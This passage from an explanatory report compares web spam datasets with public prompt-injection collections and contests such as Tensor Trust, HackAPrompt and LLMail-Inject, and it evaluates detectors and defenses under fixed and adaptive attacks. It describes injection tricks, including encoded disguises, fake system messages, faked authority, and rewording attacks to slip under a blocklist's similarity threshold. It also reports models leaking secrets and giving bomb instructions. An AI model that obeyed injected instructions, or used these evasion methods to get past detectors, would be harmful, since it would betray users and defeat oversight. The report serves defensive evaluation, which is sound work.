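Scores were lower on the second collection. Erdélyi, Benczúr and colleagues (2014), in *The Classification Power of Web Features*, report that the best entry in the 2008 contest had an AUC of 0.85. Their filter later reached 0.893 on the same data using only text features from a sample of each site's pages. Adding link features and records of how sites had changed raised this only to 0.908. They concluded that the choice of learning method probably mattered more than devising complicated new features. This finding is useful to defenders, and it depends on different teams testing on the same data.

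A 2010 contest on a new crawl of the .eu domain had a stricter rule that hosts from the same domain or internet address could not appear in both the training and the test data. One address in that crawl served 3,544 spam hosts, so with a random split a filter could have scored well just by recognizing the spammer's server. The best AUC for spam was 0.83, lower than in the earlier contests, but the mix of sites also differed, so the gap doesn't show how much those contests had overstated performance.

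Other researchers used the collections. Jones, Sankaranarayana and colleagues (2009), in *Nullification test collections for web spam and SEO*, credit them with making research in the field easier. But Kilgarriff and Suchomel report that work on web spam declined after 2009, as researchers moved on to spam in social networks.

### Old labels on a newer crawl

The best evidence of a lasting gain comes from *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets* (Cormack, Smucker and Clarke, 2010), which studied ClueWeb09, a crawl of a billion pages from early 2009 that TREC used to compare search methods. Spam had ruined many of the results. When one of the paper's own search systems ran on the full English part of the crawl, 64% of the top-ranked pages checked were spam or junk.

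They trained a simple filter on one page from each labeled host in WEBSPAM-UK2006 (767 spam pages and 7,474 others). The filter used overlapping four-character fragments, as some of the best email filters had, and ignored links. An ordinary PC scored all 500 million English pages in about 48 hours.

For comparison, they trained a second filter on 756 newly labeled pages from ClueWeb09 itself. They trained a third without human labels, using the top results for 1,000 popular searches, such as "britney spears", as examples of spam and pages from a human-edited web directory as examples of legitimate pages. A fourth combined the scores of the other three. The table shows each filter's AUC on pages judged by a different person, both for the full English crawl and for a subset of about 50 million pages.

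| Training data | Full English crawl | Smaller subset |
|---|---|---|
| WEBSPAM-UK2006 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| New labels from ClueWeb09 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Popular searches, no human labels | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| All three combined | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The old British labels therefore worked as well as new ones on ClueWeb09, even though it was crawled almost three years later and covered the general web, not just .uk sites. Most old email filters did much worse on later spam.

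Cormack and colleagues also tested whether filtering improved search by applying the four filters to the results that every team had submitted to TREC. All four raised the average share of relevant pages in the top ten. The filter with the old labels helped most when it discarded the most spam-like half of the crawl. Its benefit began to shrink when it discarded more, while the filters with newer data kept improving results on the full crawl.

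On the full English crawl, an average of 2.5 of the top ten results were relevant before filtering. Using the combined filter to discard the most spam-like 70% of pages raised this to about 4.2 and improved 36 of the 37 submissions. The exception consisted entirely of Wikipedia pages, which contained no spam to remove. One very simple search method went from last place to a score higher than any unfiltered submission.

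One team had used Yahoo's private spam labels, which helped raise its score from 1.4 relevant results in ten to 4.0. Reordering its results with the combined filter raised the score to 4.7. So a filter built partly on public data could improve results that already used a search company's own labels, at least on this crawl.

The old labels saved little work, because the 756 new labels took only 2 hours and 20 minutes to make. The filter trained on the new labels was also better at removing pages irrelevant to the search. An old public dataset is most valuable when new labels take a lot of work to make. The test covers later attacks but not attackers who knew about the filter, because the spammers of 2009 had no reason to evade one that no search engine was known to be running.

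### What had changed by 2011

*Evolutionary Study of Web Spam* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2012) repeated the Webb corpus's method with links from 6.3 million spam emails sent between May and November 2010. The new corpus had about 330,000 pages, and only 2% of them exactly matched a page in the 2006 corpus. This comparison would miss a page that differed by even a single character.

Spam hosting had also become less concentrated. Two ranges of internet addresses contained 84% of the hosting addresses in 2006 but only 50% in 2011. Wang and colleagues suggest that blocklists had forced spammers to find new addresses. Facebook, which had barely opened to the public in 2006, was now among the most common sites in the redirect chains leading to spam pages. Redirects had become rarer overall. In 2006, 58% of links led straight to the final page. For 2011, Wang and colleagues give about 70% in their conclusion,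 but the counts in their table work out to 93%.

Some of these differences may come from the collection methods. The 2011 emails came from one mail provider. Wang and colleagues kept only pages in English and visited them months after the emails arrived, when many of the pages had disappeared.

Wang and colleagues left testing filters to future work, so the effect on a filter trained on the first corpus has to be inferred. It probably depends on what the filter had learned. Webb and colleagues had built one that relied on hosting addresses and other information a server sends with a page, and Wang and colleagues report that it caught 88.2% of web spam with a false positive rate of 0.4%. A filter like that would probably have lost much of its accuracy by 2011 unless someone retrained it.

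Kilgarriff and Suchomel suspect that filters based on a page's text stay valid longer because hosts and domains change so quickly, and the ClueWeb09 result fits this. Erdélyi and colleagues also wrote that the basic tricks of web spam had not changed much recently.

But the text of web spam changes too. Kilgarriff and Suchomel, who build large text collections for linguists, found that spam was the biggest difference between their crawls of 2008 and 2012. The odd plural "jewelries" went from 35 occurrences to 18,012, and 12 of the 14 uses of "lethiferous", a rare word for deadly, were in spam. They expected old spam datasets to have limited value for people in their field, but still to be worth using.

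### What search engines did

Kilgarriff and Suchomel assume that search companies hold large, recent databases of spam, which they don't share. Yahoo did prepare the public WEBSPAM-UK collections, and search companies were well represented at AIRWeb. But there is no public evidence that a search engine deployed a filter trained on either collection.

In a 2008 post on Google's blog, Matt Cutts, who led the company's web spam team, wrote that the team used private search logs to measure spam. The team could apply a new measure to searches from earlier months to see how well Google had been doing. Google therefore had a test set of real searches, in time order, that it could keep extending, and no public collection offered anything similar.

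Google also kept its signals secret. Its Penguin update of April 2012 targeted sites that broke its rules on link schemes and keyword stuffing, and Google said it couldn't reveal the specific signals because people would use them to game the results. Castillo and Davison write that because spammers don't know which signals count, their best strategy is to fake every signal they believe a search engine uses, which is more work than faking only the right ones.

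Another approach was to make spam links worthless. This reduces the spammer's reward, whereas a better filter mainly makes spam harder to disguise. In January 2005 Google announced that links with a "nofollow" tag would earn no ranking credit, so that blogs could add the tag to links in readers' comments. Google later told sites to mark paid links in the same way, but many link sellers didn't want to, and Google had to find those links itself. In September 2016 it said that Penguin now devalued spam instead of demoting whole sites. In December 2022 it said that its SpamBrain system could detect both sites that bought links and sites that existed to pass them on, and that such links would lose any credit they had conferred.

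Spammers can also pay reputable sites to host their content. In March 2024 Google announced a policy against outside content that a reputable site hosts mainly to exploit that site's ranking, along with a rule against mass-produced pages. By late April it reported 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content in its results, by its own measure. The contest continued in 2025, when Google ran a spam update from 26 August to 22 September without saying which signals had changed. In November, after the European Commission opened an investigation into the policy on hosted content, Google defended the policy by arguing that spammers were paying publishers to display their material.

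These statements show what Google tried, but they don't allow a fair comparison with the public collections. Google hasn't published data that would let outsiders check its figures, and it changed its ranking in many other ways over the same years.

### Did spammers study the collections?

People outside universities noticed the research. In *SIGGIR Web Spam Research 2006* (2007), a blogger describes reading the journal that published the WEBSPAM-UK2006 paper to find out what search engineers were doing. Two months later, Search Engine Roundtable's *Yahoo! & Microsoft Release Papers on Web Spam* (2007) reported that members of a webmasters' forum were sharing a link to the same paper. Some readers of such sites may have been spammers, but neither page shows anyone using the data to design spam.

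Spammers probably had little to gain from the collection. The labels recorded what volunteers considered spam, not what Google or Yahoo could detect, and the pages were already on the open web. A spammer could test a trick by putting up a page and watching its ranking.

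## Public prompt-injection collections as tests of defenses

The web spam collections preserved pages that spammers had already put online. In 2023, researchers studying prompt injection had only case studies and small collections. Two groups addressed this shortage by running public competitions and keeping what the players wrote.

### Attacks written for games and prizes

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes an online game in which each player guards a bank account with a language model. The player picks an access code and writes instructions for the model, which should let in anyone who enters the code and nobody else. The code prevents players from winning by telling the model to refuse everyone, which a real application can't do. Other players try to get in without the code, and those who succeed take some of the money. Attackers can't see the instructions,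 the code or which of three models they face, but they can see the model's reply to each attempt.

Toyer and colleagues released almost everything the players wrote. The data contains 563,349 attacks (294,680 distinct) and 118,377 defenses (95,706 distinct). It includes timestamps and player IDs, so other researchers can follow an attacker's attempts in order.

HackAPrompt was a contest with $37,500 in prizes. More than 2,800 people took part, according to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023). In each of the ten challenges, players saw the full instructions they had to override and tried to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. They could choose which of three models to attack. Schulhoff and colleagues had believed their instructions were robust, but players beat nine of the ten challenges within a few days. Nobody beat the tenth,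 which accepted only emojis.

The HackAPrompt data comes in two files. One holds 560,161 prompts that players tried on the contest's test page, and 7.7% of them worked. The other holds 41,596 prompts that players submitted for points, and 83.2% of them worked, presumably because players had tested most of them first. A filter that catches 90% of the prompts in the first file may be catching mostly failed attacks.

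Tensor Trust also shows how attacks spread. Players could see the attacks on their own accounts, and they copied the best ones. Over nine weeks, the most popular method changed from simple requests to a particular role-play, then to a trick that used a rare word the model handled badly. Someone had already written about that word online, and another popular trick had appeared on Twitter. So players did use published material, but it came from posts rather than a dataset.

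To see whether the attacks worked outside the game, Toyer and colleagues adapted three of them to ask ChatGPT, Claude and Bard for a joke that the chatbots normally refused to tell. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, and the other two did no better than irrelevant text. With more editing by hand, the researchers got two commercial products to give bomb-making instructions, and they disclosed this before releasing the data. So the collection gave attackers a head start, but they still had to adapt the attacks. Attackers who only wanted to override an application's instructions hardly needed the collection, since Toyer and colleagues found that this usually took little effort.

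They also made two benchmarks from the earlier part of the data, with 775 attempts to get in without the code and 569 attempts to make the model reveal it. They kept only attacks that succeeded against at least two of three reference models, so those three score badly by design and can't be compared fairly with other models. The benchmarks also measure how often a model still accepts the right code, which matters because the smallest Llama 2 model resisted many attacks partly by refusing legitimate users too.

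### Twenty datasets in one file

Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public collections into PICorpus, the file of 444,498 distinct instructions. They surveyed datasets released between January 2022 and May 2026 and kept those that were publicly downloadable, labeled their attacks in some way and had the permissive MIT license. Tensor Trust and HackAPrompt are not among the twenty.

The merged data began as 868,374 records, almost half of them exact copies of others. Removing the copies shrank one source from 321,888 rows to 4,190. Damianakis and Psounis removed only exact copies, so two attacks that differ by a comma remain separate records.

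Entries from games and contests make up 94% of what remained, and most of those with a known outcome failed. In LLMail-Inject, 2,027 of 148,514 distinct submissions achieved their goal (1.4%). In a 2024 contest at the SaTML security conference, 2,354 of 47,682 did (4.9%). Some game entries aren't attacks at all. The corpus is therefore a good record of what people try, but its size is a poor indication of how hard a test it would be.

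Damianakis and Psounis also sorted part of the corpus by the tricks each attack uses, and one attack can use several. They compared 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks with a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, whose contestants had revised their attacks against working defenses.

| Trick | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Gives or changes a command | 99% | 99% |
| Imitates a trusted format, such as a system message | 35% | 76% |
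| Disguises the text, for example by encoding it | 5% | 69% |
| Gives a reason to comply, such as a claim of authority | 29% | 67% |
| Sets up a role or a fictional situation | 14% | 4% |
| Dictates the form of the answer | 8% | 12% |

Contestants disguised most of their attacks, but the benchmarks contain few disguised ones. This gap matters because researchers often test defenses on a single benchmark. AgentDojo, a popular benchmark for AI agents that use tools such as email, has only 36 templates in the labeled set, none of which sets up a role or dictates the form of the answer. Two other agent benchmarks make significant use of only two of the six kinds of trick.

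This comparison is limited because it rests on one contest, whose defenses probably pushed people toward disguises. Most submissions failed, so the table shows what attackers favored, not what worked. A language model did the labeling, and correcting its labels with a human-checked sample lowers the contest's share of disguised attacks to about 63%, which still leaves a very large gap. Damianakis and Psounis also examined thirteen publicly disclosed incidents and found disguised text in only one, or two if documented variants count. Many of the incidents depended mainly on how the text reached the model, for example through a comment hidden in a web page. Adding disguised attacks would make a benchmark a better test against a persistent attacker, but not necessarily more like the disclosed incidents.

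### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues studied twelve defenses of four types in a paper that came out in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Their study shows that a good score on fixed attacks can be weak evidence that a defense works.

| Type of defense | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Over 95% against all three |
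| Training the model on attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector that screens text | 4 | Over 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
| A hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | 2 | Every case against one, 76% against the other |

Nasr and colleagues ran eight of the twelve defenses on AgentDojo. The benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defenses that add instructions, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. MELON held out best of the hidden checks, but attacks succeeded against it 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked. Nasr and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the defenses, because they tested different defenses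 on different tasks.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked a range of defenses and models. The contestants beat all 40 challenges. On a subset where the researchers could compare people with automated search, people succeeded 100% of the time and automated search 69%. The figure for people pools everyone's efforts, so a typical contestant would have done worse.

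Nasr and colleagues think the fixed collections are misleading because they are small and because developers often use known attacks both to design and to test their defenses. They write that defenses that stop nearly every attack in public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. This is consistent with an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, in which Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) got past all eight defenses they tried, with success rates above 50%.

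### First tries and later tries

An attacker can gain from adapting even with few tries. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) set language models to attack one another in 21 scenarios, such as getting a reviewer to accept a paper or an assistant to leak a password. The attacking model had up to 15 tries and could see the earlier replies. The defending model started afresh each time, as if the attacker had opened a new session. The table shows the share of 945 matches that the attacker won.

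| Defending model | Won on the first try | Won within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth try. (Jain and colleagues' abstract for the ICML 2026 conference gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.) Jain and colleagues had revised the scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which probably widens the gap. The first try also differs from an attack in an old dataset, because the attacking model wrote it for the scenario.

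Learning from the replies mattered more than the number of tries. In three of the scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 matches, while attackers who had the same number of tries but couldn't see them won none of 36. The sample is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Jain and colleagues then treated the successful attacks as a fixed set, like a published dataset, and replayed the inputs from 62 winning matches against all three models. The attacks worked 67% of the time against the model they had originally beaten and 12% of the time against the other two. A model tested on attacks collected from a different model may therefore look much safer than it is. How well attacks carried over depended on the direction. Those that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked in 26 of 36 trials against Gemini, while those that had beaten Gemini worked in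 6 of 114 against GPT-5.4.

The mix of attacks also affects which model looks safest. In a larger follow-up, attackers got Claude to leak a secret in 30 of 60 matches and Gemini in 3. When the attack relied on faked authority, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 and Claude in none. Gemini would therefore look safer on a collection made up mostly of the first kind of attack, and Claude on one made up mostly of the second.

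Damianakis and Psounis report preliminary tests on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, in which an automated attacker kept revising AgentDojo's injections to make them work. It eventually succeeded on a high share of tasks, though the researchers haven't yet published the figures.

### What a fixed test is still worth

A fixed collection takes few resources to run, and everyone who uses it runs the same test. It would be useful for comparing defenses if it ranked them roughly correctly, even if its success rates were wrong. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides data for checking this. It tested eight defenses on thirteen sets of tasks, using a fixed template that combines several well-known tricks and an adaptive attack that rewrote its text after each failure. The table gives the averages for each defense. The task score measures how well the model did its normal work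 without an attack.

| Defense | Task score, no attack | Fixed template succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% | 21% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 79% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 92% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% |

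The two attacks rank the eight defenses in similar orders, with a rank correlation of about 0.75, close to that between rankings on public and private mail in the 2005 spam filter tests. The figure is rough because there are only eight defenses. The one serious exception is PISanitizer, which came second against the fixed template but sixth against the adaptive attack. Someone choosing a defense by the fixed test would have correctly rejected PromptArmor, but might well have picked PISanitizer, which seemed to stop nearly every attack without impairing the model's normal work. Attention Tracker came first in both tests only because it blocked so much that the model became nearly useless.

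A collection loses even this value once most defenses do well on it. Geng and colleagues found that PromptGuard, PIGuard and Attention Tracker stopped every attack in SEP, an older benchmark, so it can't distinguish between them. PromptArmor still let 69% of the attacks through, compared with 72% for a model with no defense. Fixed tests are therefore useful mainly for identifying weak defenses, and defenses that score well on them need harder tests.

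Some attacks get past defenses without being revised. Geng and colleagues planted false information in documents that a model used to answer questions. Such text may contain no command for a detector to find. The model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time both with no defense and with the PIGuard detector.

The adaptive results are a less certain guide to ordinary risk because Nasr and colleagues' attacks had a large budget. One of their automated methods ran 32 sessions of five attempts on each case, and another had access to a detector's confidence in each verdict. Someone who plants an injection in an email to a stranger may never see what the assistant did with it. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have some practical value because they block unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. The 8% to 17% that Jain and colleagues measured after 15 tries may be a better guide to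 an attacker with modest means, though they tested other models on other tasks.

But a successful adaptive attack doesn't always take many resources. Geng and colleagues used an attacking model with four billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer, and raised the attack's success rate against PISanitizer from 4% to 86%. An attacker who can't watch a victim's assistant may also be able to buy the same product and practice on it, as spammers did with Hotmail accounts. That works less well against a company's private assistant, whose instructions and tools the attacker can't copy.

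The owner of an application can also make repeated attempts less useful to an attacker by giving the defending model a memory of earlier ones. When Jain and colleagues did this in three scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%. The memory helps only if the application can tell that the attempts come from the same person, so an attacker could avoid this defense by opening a new account for each attempt.

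## LLMail-Inject: defenses updated with the attacks they had faced

A fixed collection of attacks can show how well a defense handles old attacks, but not what happens when defenders study those attacks and attackers then try again. LLMail-Inject, a contest Microsoft ran with researchers from ISTA and ETH Zurich, comes closest to testing this directly. In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, contestants attacked a simulated email assistant. The organizers then strengthened its defenses, partly with the attacks they had collected, and opened a second phase in March. They later published the 208,095 distinct attacks submitted by 839 participants.

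### How the contest worked

Each contestant sent one email to an imaginary user, who then asked the assistant to summarize recent messages or answer a question about them. The contestant won if the assistant sent an email the user hadn't requested, with the required address and content. For this to happen, the assistant had to retrieve the contestant's email from the mailbox, any detector had to let it through, and the model had to call its email-sending tool with those details. In one of the four scenarios, the outgoing message also had to contain sensitive data from the user's inbox.

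Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) lists five defense settings:

| Setting | How it works |
|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text, for example with a special character between words, so that the model can tell it from instructions |
| Prompt Shields | A classifier trained on known attacks screens the text |
| LLM judge | A language model reads the text and decides whether it is an attack |
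| TaskTracker | Compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the email, to see whether it has drifted from the user's task |
| All combined | One email has to get past all four |

The four scenarios, five settings and two models (Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o mini) combined into 40 levels, which contestants could attempt in any order. Under Microsoft's published contest rules, they knew which defenses they faced but couldn't read the assistant's replies. After each try, they learned which stages the email had passed. Each team could submit one entry a minute.

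The first phase drew 370,724 submissions from 224 teams. Fewer than 1% of the submissions succeeded, but the winner, who worked alone under the name 0xSombra, solved 36 of the 40 levels. In Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), 0xSombra says that a real attacker would first test on their own accounts, where they could also read the replies.

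### What changed in the second phase

Microsoft kept two of the scenarios but changed nearly everything about the defense. The organizers added a blocklist to catch the successful attacks from the first phase and paraphrases of them. They also cleaned the incoming text, rewrote the judge's prompt, installed the latest version of Prompt Shields and updated TaskTracker to use newer models. They reworded the assistant's instructions and the user's request to discourage the model from obeying instructions in emails. Microsoft attributes only the blocklist to the earlier submissions, although the organizers' experience of the first phase probably shaped the other changes.

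*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) counts how many submissions met each condition in each phase.

| Share of submissions | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant retrieved the email | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Email escaped detection | 50.6% | 48.5% |
| Model called the tool | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Attack fully succeeded | 0.81% | 0.34% |

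Contestants needed an average of about 123 submissions per success in the first phase and 297 in the second. Beating the improved defenses took about 2.4 times as many submissions, but contestants still managed it. PICorpus has a higher success rate for this contest, 1.4%, partly because it counts each distinct text only once.

The share of emails that escaped detection hardly changed, even though the organizers had updated every detector. Contestants knew about the blocklist, so they had a strong reason to write new attacks. Most of the improvement appears at a later stage, where fewer emails got the model to call its tool, which may be due to the reworded instructions. But the levels that used only Spotlighting had no detector, so every email there counted as undetected. A change in the mix of levels could therefore hide a real improvement in detection.

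Detectors did matter within the contest, since many more attacks might have succeeded without them. The contest recorded a tool call even when a detector had flagged the email, and the counts from Hashmi and colleagues imply that detectors flagged about five in six of the emails that triggered a tool call.

The comparison between phases can't isolate the value of the collected attacks. All the defenses changed at once, half the scenarios were removed, and the prize money fell from $10,000 to $6,000. Different people may have taken part, and those who returned had practice. A cleaner experiment would have assigned contestants at random to assistants with and without the blocklist and changed nothing else.

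The contestants also had less data than the organizers. Microsoft was still analyzing the submissions when the second phase opened, so contestants probably had little to study beyond their own attempts. The phases are therefore better evidence of what defenders gain from attack data that attackers mostly haven't seen than of what they gain from a public dataset. They are also weak evidence of how long the gain lasts, since the second phase began only weeks after the first ended.

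### How a blocklist recognizes a paraphrase

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes filters built from fixed text patterns as fast and precise on known attacks, but notes that attackers can get past them by substituting synonyms.

The usual remedy is to compare meanings, and *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) sets out the steps. The defender collects known attacks from public repositories, research datasets and red-team exercises. An encoder model turns each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The defender runs each incoming message through the same encoder and compares the result with every stored attack. A common measure is

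similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the two embeddings. The value is 1 when they point in the same direction, and the filter flags any message whose similarity to a stored attack exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a stored attack tells an assistant to forward a password. A paraphrase of it might score 0.92 for similarity, a colleague's harmless request to forward some meeting minutes 0.80, and an attack disguised as a calendar entry 0.55. A threshold of 0.85 blocks the paraphrase and lets the colleague's request through. To block the calendar entry too, the defender would have to lower the threshold to 0.55 or below, which would also block the colleague's request.

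This method is convenient because a defender can add a new attack without retraining anything. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* also credits it with a low miss rate on variations of known techniques, which are much easier to catch than an unfamiliar attack family. Microsoft called its own list "high-precision", which means that most of what it blocks is an attack, but a list can be precise without catching anything new.

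Publishing the stored attacks lets attackers test new ones in private, as they can against a spam filter trained on public mail. Someone with the stored attacks and a similar encoder can reword a new attack until its similarity to them drops below the likely detection threshold.

### Classifiers trained on one phase and tested on the next

The two phases also let outsiders test whether a classifier trained on earlier attacks works on later ones. Hashmi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from an email's text how far it would get, and scored them by F-measure, where 1 is perfect. For comparison, they shuffled the data and tested on a random part of it.

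| What the classifier predicts | Random split | Trained on phase 1, tested on phase 2 | Same, with the best possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email escapes detection | 0.821 | 0.457 | 0.654 |
| Model calls the tool | 0.527 | 0.077 | 0.137 |
| Attack fully succeeds | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.024 |

The last column uses a threshold chosen using the phase 2 results, which no real defender would have. Even so, the classifiers did much worse than on shuffled data. A low F-measure is unsurprising in the row for full successes because they were so rare, but the drop in the other rows is hard to dismiss.

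Some of this fall reflects changes in the defenses rather than in the attacks. Whether an email escapes detection depends on the detector, and the organizers had replaced the detectors between phases. Among emails that the assistant had retrieved, the phase 1 classifier predicted which ones would escape slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.455. That is about what one would expect if the new defenses were good at stopping emails that resembled earlier successful attacks. The performance of a classifier meant to recognize injections in general, whether or not they succeeded, might have fallen less.

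Hashmi and colleagues found one kind of prediction that still seemed to work. Once the model had called its tool, a classifier trained on phase 1 predicted whether the email would go to the attacker's chosen address, with an F-measure of 0.939. They suggest that defenders check a tool's arguments separately from the text that prompted the call. This is sensible, but the prediction's AUC was only 0.625, so the high F-measure may mostly reflect how often emails went to the attacker's address.

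### Detection rates and false alarms

In the organizers' results, the LLM judge caught 99.4% of attacks, while the text classifiers they tested caught 60% to 68%. A judge can assess what an email is meant to make the assistant do, which may make it less dependent on familiar wording, but it requires running a language model on every message. Contestants also found ways around it. Tsun-Han Chiang, who won third prize, reported that the judge detected his imitations of the hidden markers that separate turns in a conversation, so he tried surrounding them with HTML, which is full of similar symbols.

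LLMail-Inject contains very little ordinary mail for measuring or reducing a detector's false alarms. Hashmi and colleagues had only 203 harmless emails from it, compared with hundreds of thousands of attacks. A classifier they trained on LLMail-Inject and BIPIA, an older collection of indirect injections, wrongly flagged 65.2% of the 339 prompts in NotInject, which are harmless but contain words typical of attacks, such as "ignore".

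Adding NotInject examples to the training data cut the false alarms to 0.6%. The classifier's AUC for separating BIPIA's attacks from its harmless texts stayed at about 0.90. The new examples came from the same small collection as the test examples, so the improvement could be smaller on real mail. Still, a few hundred well-chosen harmless messages may have helped this classifier more than another hundred thousand attacks would have. Spam researchers had also been short of legitimate mail.

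A classifier trained only on LLMail-Inject didn't transfer well to other injections. Its AUC on BIPIA was 0.572, not much better than chance, compared with 0.904 for a classifier trained on BIPIA itself. The BIPIA classifier transferred better, with an AUC of 0.780 on LLMail-Inject. The contest's attacks all pursued the same kind of goal in the same kind of email, and a classifier can learn those circumstances rather than what an injection is. Fomin tried several standard corrections for detectors that learn the quirks of their datasets, such as giving some training examples more weight, but none closed the gap.

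A detector may miss an attack it was trained on if the attack arrives in a different form. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined PIGuard, whose training data included 53 of the 62 attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark, but only as short prompts. When the same attacks appeared inside the longer text that an agent's tools return, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had seen and 55.8% of those it hadn't. A detector from Horizon-Labs was trained on the kind of text agents read. Its training data did not overlap with the benchmarks, but it led both agent tests, catching 82.2% and 100% of attacks with almost no false alarms. So a defender who updates a classifier with collected attacks should probably embed them in the kind of text the classifier will screen.

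Other researchers have used LLMail-Inject mainly to build and test detectors. *CourtGuard* (2025) tested a detector made of several cooperating language models on a random sample of 5,000 submissions, balanced by phase. At the contest's overall success rate, only about 36 of those would have succeeded. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) built its own dataset by keeping only distinct English submissions that contained the word "system" and pairing them with clean versions. Two detectors evaluated on LLMail-Inject may therefore have been tested on quite different attacks.

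### Old submissions against other models

The contest's attacks were also useful for testing models that its participants had never faced. When the organizers replayed attacks from the dataset, 58% succeeded on GPT-4o, 47% on the later GPT-5 mini and 32% on Meta SecAlign. These rates are far above the contest's own, presumably because most contest submissions were failed drafts and the replays used stronger attacks. The replay rates don't show how often a random entry from the dataset would work.

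The result for Meta SecAlign is the most revealing, because it had done so well on earlier tests. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, reported these attack success rates for the 70-billion-parameter version and for the ordinary Llama model it was built from:

| Benchmark | Ordinary Llama | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (agents that use tools) | 14.7% | 1.9% |
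| SEP (instructions mixed into data) | 99.7% | 4.0% |
| WASP (agents that browse the web), complete attacks | 2.4% | 0% |

The training made a very large difference on SEP. The other two benchmarks could show less improvement because their attacks seldom worked even on the undefended model. On WASP, for example, the attack success rate fell only from 2.4% to 0%.

The replays suggest that a fixed test is much harder when people have revised its attacks against working defenses than when it uses a few templates. It is still easier to withstand than an attacker who can adapt to the model. The attacks that Nasr and colleagues tuned to Meta SecAlign beat it 96% of the time, though on different tasks. Even so, a developer who had tested only on the older benchmarks would have learned something important from the 32% result.

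The file could also help an attacker, since roughly half of the replayed attacks worked on GPT-5 mini with no further effort. The attacker would still have to change the address and the goal, and get past any other defenses around the model.

### New attacks made from the collection

The organizers later used the data as an attacker might. They sorted the submissions into a taxonomy of techniques and used it to produce 500 new prompts. Of these, 90 (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) on GPT-5.2, both released well after the contest.

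A company could use these prompts to find weaknesses in its own assistant, and an attacker could use them to break into it. Even a 2% success rate matters if the attacker can test the prompts first. Someone with their own copy of the assistant could try all 500, keep the ten that worked and send a victim only those, while an attacker without a copy would have to send hundreds of suspicious emails.

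How much the dataset contributed to the new prompts' success depends on how many would have worked if the same generator had written them without the taxonomy. A capable language model has already learned many injection techniques from public discussion. The taxonomy may mainly have added variety, which *PIPETTE* found automated attackers tend to lack. In that case, an attacker could get much of the benefit from a short description of each technique, and withholding the 208,095 texts would offer little protection unless the researchers also withheld their analysis.

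### Why the organizers released everything

When Microsoft launched the contest, it told participants that their techniques might apply to real systems and encouraged them to enter Zero Day Quest, its separate event that accepted attacks on real products. Participants were also warned in the rules that their entries might become part of a public dataset.

Some later contests withheld their attacks, but the LLMail-Inject organizers released the whole collection, along with the contest's code. The organizers said this would help others evaluate existing defenses and build better ones, and they hoped it would support work on structural solutions that keep instructions separate from data. A sample of successful attacks would have served some of these purposes, but Hashmi and colleagues needed the failed ones to follow attacks from stage to stage, and the complete record to compare the phases.

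Microsoft's approach to its own products also makes the release easier to justify. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) explains that it continually updates Prompt Shields for new techniques but doesn't rely on blocking every injection. It also tries to design systems so that a successful injection does no harm. For example, after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through an image's URL, Microsoft blocked that route in ordinary code. It then looked for variants and blocked other routes, including certain untrusted links.

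Such measures don't depend on whether the attacker has read the dataset. The assistant in LLMail-Inject could send an email on its own, so one tool call was enough to win. Copilot in Outlook can draft a message, but the user has to approve the text and send it. An attacker who copied a winning entry from the dataset would also have to get the user to approve and send the message.

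## Training models on collected attacks

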